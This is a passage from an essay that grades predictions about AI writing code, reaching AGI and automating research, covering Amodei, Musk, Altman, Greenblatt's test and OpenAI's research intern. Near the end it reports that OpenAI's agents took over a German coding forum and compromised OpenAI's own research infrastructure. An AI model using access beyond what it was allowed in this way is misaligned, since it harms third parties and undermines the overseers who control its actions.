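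### What happened in 2026

The share kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that he had not written any code for over two months and that across Anthropic the AI share was "pretty much 100%". An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon had also stopped writing code. Anthropic's spokesperson gave a lower company-wide figure of 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Cherny's estimate may have been higher because he was an unusually heavy user. He posted that he had submitted 22 batches of changes one day and 27 the day before.

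In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged. That figure is a little conservative, because Anthropic cannot trace every line to its source and some of the rest came from older automatic tools, not people. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the share was over 90% of code contributions by September, according to Anthropic's IPO prospectus. If "contributions" roughly means merged lines, Amodei's prediction came true for his own company after at most eighteen months instead of six, a slippage ratio of about 3. Greenblatt's range of nine to fifteen months ended in June 2026, so it may have been slightly optimistic too.

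The "essentially all" part fell due in March. By then it was true of some individual engineers but not of Anthropic as a whole.

The technology writer John Gruber had marked the prediction's first anniversary in his calendar, expecting to laugh at Amodei. Instead, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) on 13 March that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code, and probably more. He still called the prediction "facile" because it suggested that AI would write the code programmers would otherwise have written, when much of the new code belonged to apps and libraries that nobody would have written without AI. He thought people might still be writing about as many lines as a year earlier, while AI wrote ten times as many.

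Gruber offered no measurement, and the published ones were much lower than 90%. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 estimated that AI had written about 29% of the functions in American code on GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work. The study covered only Python, and the code it examined was written some time before publication. Nolan's figure of about 30% for Microsoft was already nine months old.

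More recent data from GitHub fit Gruber's guess better. Programmers, and now AI agents, save their work there in batches called commits. GitHub received about a billion commits in all of 2025, or 19 million a week, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic. If people were still making commits at the 2025 rate and agents were responsible for the whole increase, agents would account for about 93% of the total. That assumption is very uncertain, and a commit may contain one line or ten thousand. Anthropic also found, in a separate analysis of how people use Claude Code, that the share of GitHub projects with some activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Interpreted as broadly as possible, Amodei's 90% prediction may have come true during 2026, but it is impossible to say when.

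### More code is not the same as more work done

Even if the 90% figure were correct, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster programmers work. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand. It adopts an AI tool, keeps writing its 1,000 lines, and has the tool produce another 9,000 lines a week of extra tests, charts and small utilities. AI now writes 90% of the team's code but hasn't replaced any of the code people wrote by hand. The extra code may be useful, but little of it was important enough for anyone to write before.

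Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 40% of the week, and AI does nine-tenths of it in no time at all, the engineer works

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6

times as fast. The 40% is only an illustration, but the logic is general and engineers know it as Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Time spent checking the AI's code lowers the gain further. Greenblatt guessed that an AI share of 90% would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. One of his readers found this hard to believe and expected at least four times, on the grounds that a good company doesn't merge code it has no use for. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Amodei himself had spoken in October 2025 of teams that were roughly ten times as productive.

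Anthropic has since published enough to compare several measures.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day by a typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Researchers' median estimate of their own output with AI against without it, March 2026 | About 4 times |
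| Speed at which its models improve on well-specified tasks, October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

The last figure is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to internal data for the assessment. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the published version. The four rows have different baselines, and progress in AI also depends on computing power, which more code cannot supply. Still, 45 times as much code accompanied about twice the progress. The researchers' estimate of four times is probably also too high. Anthropic agrees, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

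Reviewing this code has become a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Deciding what to do has changed more slowly than writing code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's figure for September, when Claude was writing over 90% of the code.

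The extra code includes useful work, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which is why nobody had done it. Greenblatt also thinks the share of merged lines is worth tracking, since it is at least easy to measure.

Amodei's next prediction about programming, made at Davos in January 2026, was closer to what people care about. He said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. The 26% figure suggests that AI is still some way from doing "most or all" of the work, even at Anthropic, though it is not a direct test because it covers research as well as engineering.

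### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

In January 2025, two months before Amodei's prediction, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. This claim is more meaningful than one about the share of code AI writes, because a mid-level engineer has to understand a problem and choose an approach as well as write code. It is also much harder to grade, because Zuckerberg proposed no test.

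In Anthropic's account of how its own staff progress, new engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones get a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which goals are worth pursuing. The AI engineer Zuckerberg predicted for 2025 would roughly fit the middle group. On the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude succeeded about 26% of the time around November 2025 and 76% of the time in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged what counted as success. Many of Anthropic's staff also thought that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

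An engineer who failed three out of four open-ended assignments would not keep a mid-level job. The fairest grade for the prediction is false at the end of 2025 and arguably met by May 2026, so it took about 1.4 times as long as predicted. That is closer to on time than nearly every prediction about self-driving cars, but the grade relies on a competitor's data and doesn't cover the models Meta had built by then.

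Zuckerberg told Nadella at a Meta conference in April 2025 that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within the next year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Only Meta could say what half the development of that project amounted to.

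## Predictions that AGI would arrive by a stated year

AGI means more than writing software, so predicting when it will arrive is a bigger claim than predicting when AI will write code, and usually a vaguer one. The best-known dates come from Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Musk has moved his date several times, and most of Altman's remarks were too vague to be judged right or wrong. Anthropic described what it expected in enough detail for outsiders to check, but the date it gave is only now arriving.

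### Musk's dates

In an April 2024 interview, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He defined AGI as an AI smarter than the smartest human and said it would probably come in 2025, and within two years. Neither prediction came true. The best models of 2025 beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that year, scored only 57% on the test in *A Definition of AGI*, which covers the abilities of a well-educated adult.

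He has since given at least three later dates.

| When he spoke | Claim | Due | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Possibly the end of 2026, at the latest 2027 | 11 to 23 months |
| Aug 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| Sept 2026 | AI ahead of people in every field | End of 2027, at the latest 2028 | 15 to 27 months |

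The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, compared the April 2024 and August 2026 statements and argued that Musk had simply pushed back the date without saying so (Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). That is mostly fair, but the wording changed too. The August version excludes physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it also requires AI to be superhuman at everything else, which is harder than being smarter than one person. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reports that three weeks after the August statement Musk dropped the restriction to digital work and allowed an extra year.

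Musk's longer-range prediction has stayed about five years away. In April 2024 he thought AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years. In July 2026, 27 months later, he told The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that it would take about five years.

On 22 November 2026, after news of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reprints the message. He did not define the term. Two months earlier he had expected AI to lead in every field by the end of 2027 at the soonest, so either he thought AI had beaten that forecast by a year or he meant something less by "super intelligence". If a grader accepted the announcement as the arrival of the AI he described in April 2024, the slippage ratio would be 1.5, far better than his record on cars.

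Musk kept predicting that AGI was one or two years away, so someone who heard him in 2024, in January 2026 and in September 2026 would have learned almost nothing about when to expect it. AI improved enormously while he was moving the date, and a prediction that keeps moving this way can still turn out to be right.

### What Altman actually predicted

People often say that Altman predicted AGI for 2025, citing a November 2024 interview. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked him what he was excited about in 2025. Altman answered "AGI", then said that he was expecting a child and had never been so excited about anything.

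Altman's answer about AGI in 2025 was probably a joke, or at most a careless answer, and should not be counted as a failed prediction. Tan had asked what he was looking forward to, and a person can be excited in 2025 about something that arrives later. Altman did say in the same interview that OpenAI basically knew what it had to do to reach AGI, which supports reading his answer as a forecast. But in September 2024 he had written that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In January 2025, when rumours of a breakthrough were spreading, he posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

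He made a real forecast that same January, when he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably be developed during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends on 20 January 2029. "Probably" means better than even odds, and the deadline is clear, but he gave no test for whether a system counts as AGI.

Also in January 2025, in an essay called *Reflections*, he wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote "may", the prediction could not turn out false. If he had written "will", the fairest grade would be partly true. Several companies released agents in 2025, and by that autumn AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged. Outside software, it is much harder to find a company where agents had changed output by December.

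In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". That December he suggested on a podcast that AGI had already arrived without changing the world very much, and that people should agree on a definition of superintelligence instead. He proposed defining it as a system that is better than any person, even one helped by AI, at being president of the United States or running a large company or laboratory. This is a clear case of a speaker redefining a term. If AGI had arrived by December 2025, his forecast that it would arrive during Trump's term came true in the term's first year, but he didn't say which system qualified or in which month it arrived.

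By September 2026 he had supposedly gone further, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" a few days before OpenAI used it to market a new model. The quotation comes from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that a bot seems to have written. It needs a better source, though it fits what he had been saying for a year. At about the same time he told the journalist Alex Heath that he now thought a short path to superintelligence "may happen", which he had not thought a year earlier, but he gave no date.

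### Amodei's first date, and a much bigger claim

In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, just as that period began. Most people who spent an hour with it would have found it at least as knowledgeable as an educated acquaintance, though stranger in its mistakes, so the prediction arguably came true on time. *A Definition of AGI* applied a stricter test and rated GPT-5 little more than halfway to AGI.

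His next forecast was about something far more capable. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* of October 2024, Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system that

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and so can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels;
- can use a computer in every way that a person working remotely can;
- can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking questions when it needs to;
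- can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Anthropic and Amodei have attached dates to this description with very different degrees of confidence.

| Date | Where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | None |
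| Mar 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| Mar 2025 | The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | 20 January 2029 |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | First half of 2027 |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | As little as one to two years away, or considerably further | None |

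Ryan Greenblatt, who had also graded the prediction about code, found the discrepancies between the first four. The blog post attributes "we expect" to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he wrote only "could". This may have been careless editing, but the blog post's wording is the one to grade because it is an official statement, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like it was still the company's view.

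In his January 2026 essay, Amodei moved the earliest date from late 2026 to January 2027 and returned to wording that can't be proved wrong. He did not withdraw the earlier forecast.

### Greenblatt's test

In November 2025 Greenblatt tried to settle in advance how anyone would know whether Anthropic had been right. He published the result as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to check, so he asked what work such a system could take over, and inferred three things from Amodei's description:

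- AI could do all or virtually all of the research and development that improves AI, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, AI could do virtually all the work that people at a given company or laboratory can do remotely.
- AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

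If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt counts the forecast as false. This allows two extra months, since he takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. He considers AI research the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Anthropic never said it would release powerful AI to the public, so a company could keep the first evidence private for a while, though he expects some of it to become public soon.

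The test rests on Greenblatt's reading of Amodei's essay, and he invited Anthropic to correct that reading. He considered the objection that a system might be smarter than any Nobel laureate and still need people for parts of AI research, since a research company relies on many different minds. He reasonably rejected it because a "country" of geniuses presumably includes many different minds.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic gave no number, so he assumed that "we expect" meant about 50%. On those figures, if July 2027 comes without powerful AI, Greenblatt wins on the logarithmic score by log₂(0.94 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.9 bits. That slightly less than doubles the odds in his favour, so it would be only mild evidence against Anthropic's judgement. If powerful AI arrives in time, Anthropic wins by log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.06), or about 3.1 bits. That multiplies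 the odds in its favour by more than eight, which would be strong evidence for its judgement.

### A timetable for powerful AI by March 2027

If Anthropic's forecast is right, waiting until July 2027 to check it would leave governments no time to prepare. Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the months before then, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He started from AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, in which something like powerful AI exists in September 2027. He judged that real progress was about four months behind the scenario. For powerful AI to exist by March 2027, the rest of the scenario would have to happen in about 60% of the time the scenario allows.

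| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half |
| Mar 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| Sept 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| Dec 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| Feb 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | |
| Mar 2027 | Powerful AI | |

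The task lengths are the time a competent engineer would need without special knowledge of the project. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in the table, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that would take an engineer nearly a day.

Greenblatt's main reason was a trend METR had measured in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 50% of the time. Extending the trend, Greenblatt got a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, or 3 hours if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. He halved METR's horizons to estimate how AI would do on real work inside an AI company, which is messier than test tasks.

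He also expected delays that the trend would not show. METR compares AI with good engineers, and AI often needs more than another year to match the best ones. The last few abilities that a job needs may be the hardest to automate. Even after AI took over all engineering, powerful AI might still be one to four years away.

On the other side, AI might speed up its own development early, or companies might find a much better way to train it. Greenblatt thought that even engineers working ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the simpler argument that AI could hardly do this kind of programming eighteen months earlier, that every test anyone could name looked likely to be solved within a year or two, and that people had been using the time-horizon trend to make predictions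 for only a short while.

A reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule puts the chance that a pattern will hold for another year, after holding for *n* years without a break, at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

METR's trend had held for six years, which gives a 7/8 chance that it holds for the next year, an 8/9 chance that it then holds for the year after, and about a 78% chance that it holds for both. The chance of a break is therefore 22%, and the chance of an upward break is 11% if breaks in either direction are equally likely. Only a very large upward break would bring powerful AI by early 2027, so 6% looked about right.

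### Where things stood in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt had expected 16 hours by the end of December and a doubling time of about five and a half months. One reader had correctly objected that the real doubling time was closer to three and a half months.

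The two horizons measure slightly different things. Greenblatt extended results from METR's older tasks, while the 27 hours comes from newer, harder ones with checkable answers. AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Both facts suggest that, if anything, AI was further ahead of his forecast than the two figures show.

On task length, AI was still seven or eight months behind the timetable that leads to powerful AI in March, about where Greenblatt had said it would be. Halving 27 hours, as Greenblatt did, gives about 13 hours of real engineering work. That falls between the timetable's milestones for March 2026 (a day, or 8 working hours) and June (two weeks, or 80 hours), and is much nearer to the March milestone.

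If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 110 hours by July 2027, or 55 hours on real work, which is about a week and a half of work. The timetable had AI completing tasks of "many months" before it could take over engineering. If "many months" means at least three, AI would complete such tasks around the middle of 2028. This would be too late for "late 2026 or early 2027" but would leave some time to meet the other promise in Anthropic's submission, powerful AI by January 2029. The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has not been constant so far.

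The evidence on speed is better for Anthropic. In March 2026, its researchers estimated a speed-up of about four times, compared with 1.8 times in the timetable, though their estimate is probably too high. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is harder to dismiss. Greenblatt had expected a gain of only 70% even from engineers ten times as fast. AI seems to have helped its own development sooner than he thought it could, which was one of the main points in dispute.

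Direct measurement showed that AI research was far from automatic in September 2026, when Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. The first part of Greenblatt's test requires that share to be close to 100% within ten months of that date.

In autumn 2026, AI fully met one part of Amodei's description by proving unsolved theorems, including the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers who maintain the proof checker Lean verified that proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof, forecasters did not expect one until 2035.

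Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust smooth trends, but AI research is harder to test than mathematics. A proof checker gives a clear result with little time or computing power, while an experiment on a large AI model can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and its result may be ambiguous. Claude also had human guidance on the proof. According to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026), Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote that he guided Claude at first and that it later left him "in awe". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that for that month's discoveries in general, including some proposed theories in physics, people still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and had to make sense of the results.

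Greenblatt had also written down how he would update his forecast. If AI had kept up with the timetable through June 2026, he would have raised his estimate for early 2027 to perhaps 15% and put even odds on powerful AI by the start of 2031. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timetable, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later. The second case fairly describes 2026, so his rules would put the estimate for early 2027 between 6% and 15%, and the speed of Anthropic's progress is a reason to choose the upper part of that range. Anthropic's forecast will probably fail, but it looks less far-fetched than it did to many readers in 2025.

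### "Welcome to the AGI era"

While Anthropic's forecast was still open, other people in the industry announced that AGI had already arrived. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did so twice in 2026. In March he cited the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and said that an AI could run a company worth $1 billion, though not Nvidia. In late August he told investors that AGI made little sense as a milestone because AI had already reached it for certain tasks. He declared its arrival again on 6 September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that his praise for Astra included the fact that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

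Greg Brockman's claim for Astra was weaker than most headlines suggested. At OpenAI's briefing on 3 September, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which was widely quoted. By that evening, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brockman thought Astra qualified as AGI. The headlines had some basis, since Brockman said elsewhere "I do think we're there", but they left out his doubts.

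Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is a much harder test than Brockman's, because much valuable work is physical or happens face to face. Rodney Brooks told Marcus in September that no humanoid robot in use was close to even 1% as productive as a person. Some specialists also rejected OpenAI's claim (Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026)).

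The same AI systems pass or fail depending on which of these tests a grader uses.

| Test | Who set it | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seems like a well-educated person for an hour | Amodei, 2023 | Arguably met in 2025 |
| Proves unsolved theorems | Amodei, as one part of powerful AI | Met |
| Could run a company worth $1 billion | Huang, March 2026 | Unknown until somebody tries it |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Not met |
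| Does virtually all AI research | Greenblatt, for powerful AI | Not met as of September 2026 |
| Beats people in every field | Musk, September 2026 | Not met, and not due until the end of 2027 |

Two people who disagree in December 2026 about whether AGI has arrived or is still years away may agree on every fact about what AI can do, because they use different tests for AGI. The choice of test also affects which forecasters were right. Amodei's 2023 prediction came true on time by the first test, but nobody who named 2025 or 2026 was right by the definition in OpenAI's charter.

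On 22 November, hours after Musk announced that superintelligence was here, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, wrote more cautiously that it "is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang thought AI models would clearly become clever enough to take over AI research completely, and that what remained was specialist knowledge, "plumbing" and experimentation. He gave no date for overcoming these obstacles, which resemble the last few missing abilities that Greenblatt expected to cause delays. Greenblatt's test requires all of AI research to be automated by July 2027.

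## OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026

OpenAI also wants AI to take over AI research, but it set an easier first goal. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two internal goals: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first. If the deadline was the end of that month, the slippage ratio is about 0.9. Few claims about self-driving cars have a ratio that low. OpenAI barely described the intern in 2025, so it is harder to say whether this is the one it had in mind.

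### The goal as OpenAI first stated it

The transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025) shows that Pachocki and Altman both spoke loosely about the target. Pachocki warned that the dates might be "quite wrong", then said OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a lot of computing power. Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," then called it "plausible" that by September 2026 OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". He gave a starker warning in his summary on X afterwards, writing "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

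Calling something "plausible" commits a speaker to very little. If September had passed without an intern, everything the two men said would still have been true, so the result is evidence of OpenAI's engineering more than of Altman's forecasting. Some listeners heard a firmer claim. A writer at The Information singled out Pachocki's "very specific prediction" that OpenAI expected such systems by September, though Pachocki was specific only about the date, not about the system.

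Neither man said how long the intern's tasks would be or how often it would have to succeed. The closest thing to a test was that it should "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. In his summary, Altman added that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. When OpenAI announced its success, it didn't say how many GPUs were involved, so outsiders can't check that part.

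### Whether the bar moved

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) defines an intern as an AI system that can do "well-defined" research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of this definition was public well before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent "well-defined" and "a few days" in September to fit what it had built. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. In April, Pachocki said on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), that an intern and a full researcher would differ in how long they could work mostly by themselves and in how precisely someone had to specify the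 task. The intern would carry out a particular idea, such as a different way to run an evaluation. He did not expect that anyone could tell a system in 2026 to "go solve alignment", meaning to work out how to make AI reliably follow human intentions.

OpenAI did lower its target in one respect. In April Pachocki expected the system to work "mostly autonomously", whereas the September definition puts it under human direction. OpenAI doesn't say whether that means a person assigns the task and then leaves the agent alone, or corrects it every couple of hours.

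The goal also changed from an effect on research in the 2025 version to an ability in the 2026 definition, so a system could meet the new definition without saving anyone any time. OpenAI probably believes it met the older goal too, since it reports a broad impression among its staff that agents are speeding up research. But a similar impression among Anthropic's researchers was probably too optimistic.

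By the spring of 2026, the goal was also less ambitious than it had sounded in October. A year earlier, Pachocki had used no AI in his own programming, not even autocomplete. By March, according to The Decoder, AI could spend a weekend on an experiment that had once taken him a week of coding and finish it, although he would not yet let it "design the whole thing". If that was typical, AI was already doing several days of a skilled researcher's work six months before the deadline.

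### How much the agents worked

OpenAI published several figures in September and more in a follow-up on 18 November. They fall into two groups. The first measures only how much researchers use AI agents.

| Measure of use | Figure |
|---|---|
| Time agents spent running, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday |
| Median researcher's use of agents, mid-August | More than $600 a day |
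| Use at the 90th percentile, mid-August | More than $7,000 a day |
| Experiments per researcher who runs any, August | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 |

The first figure is the easiest to misread because it measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, not how much they produced. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day OpenAI's researchers work. To get this figure, OpenAI added up the hours for which all agents ran, including helper agents started by other agents, and divided by eight. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. An agent that takes five hours to do what a person does in one adds five hours to the total, so a slower agent would make the figure look better.

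The dollar figures have a similar weakness, because they show what outside customers would pay for the same use, and a researcher can spend $600 on a failed experiment as easily as on a good one. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were running up as much as $23,000 a day.

The number of experiments measures research more directly, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents.

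### How often the agents succeeded

The second group of figures shows whether the agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI had an AI system read records of the agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results for tasks that agents completed without help.

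| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months. They also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Neither row reaches the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. Tasks in the second row are roughly twice as long as those in the first, and October's success rate is about a quarter lower. If each further doubling lowered the rate by another quarter, agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. This is a crude guess, partly because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Whether that rate would meet the definition depends on the meaning of "can", since an agent that succeeds once in five attempts can sometimes do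 the task, but few managers would say that an intern with that record can do it.

The definition allows human help, though, and the agents do much better with it. In the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If half of the successes still involved an intervention in October, agents and people together completed about 70% of such tasks, a respectable rate for a closely supervised intern. On this evidence, the intern probably exists under the September definition, but it falls well short of working mostly by itself on tasks that long.

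OpenAI's September charts left out tasks whose outcome the AI judge could not determine. The Rundown AI notes that this limits how broadly the charts can be interpreted. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to check, the true rates are lower than the published ones.

Pachocki said in the 2025 livestream that models could then perform tasks that take people about five hours, citing their results in programming competitions. A year later, agents working without help still failed to finish about two-thirds of real research tasks of roughly that length, which shows why such an estimate needs a success rate. Competition problems are fully specified and have definite answers, whereas an agent in a research laboratory may have to find out what the person wanted and which of several old scripts still works.

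### Whether research got faster

Finishing more tasks does not necessarily produce better AI models sooner. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with its figures, because the tasks that agents do worst would become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Planning was one of those tasks. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal part. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

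OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sensibly separates inputs, such as spending on agents, from process and outputs. It lists lines of code changed, research experiments, and an index of OpenAI's models' abilities as outputs, although in September OpenAI had called code and experiments easy to measure and hard to interpret. Anthropic produced 45 times as much code but made about twice the progress, which is a good reason to leave code out of the outputs. The index is a better measure because it concerns the models themselves, although it would also rise if OpenAI simply trained them with more computing power.

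### A company that graded its own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), published the day after the announcement, objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside the company can check the results. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate, but it advises readers to trust the announcement no more than they would any other company's assessment of itself.

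The definition also covers only whether the intern can do the tasks, not how it behaves. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that OpenAI announced its success only days after acknowledging that its agents had taken over a German coding forum. In July, OpenAI had also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. A human intern who did either of these things would lose the job.

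In OpenAI's defence, it said in advance that it might fail, and it published figures that make its success look less impressive. Jungco and Gear Live both base their criticisms largely on the September post, where OpenAI reported the human interventions, the growth in computing power and the small share of planning. In November OpenAI added the 25% success rate, which a company interested only in publicity would have withheld. Amodei, by contrast, first called his prediction about code "absolutely true" and mentioned the exceptions only when Benioff asked.

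This candour makes it less likely that OpenAI invented or distorted its numbers. But OpenAI never said beforehand what success rate would count as failure, so it could have declared the goal met at 20% or at 60%. The 2025 hedges don't fix this, because a goal with no threshold is nearly impossible to miss. The fairest grade is that OpenAI met the goal on time under a reasonable but undemanding definition, based on evidence that only OpenAI has seen in full.

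### The automated researcher of March 2028

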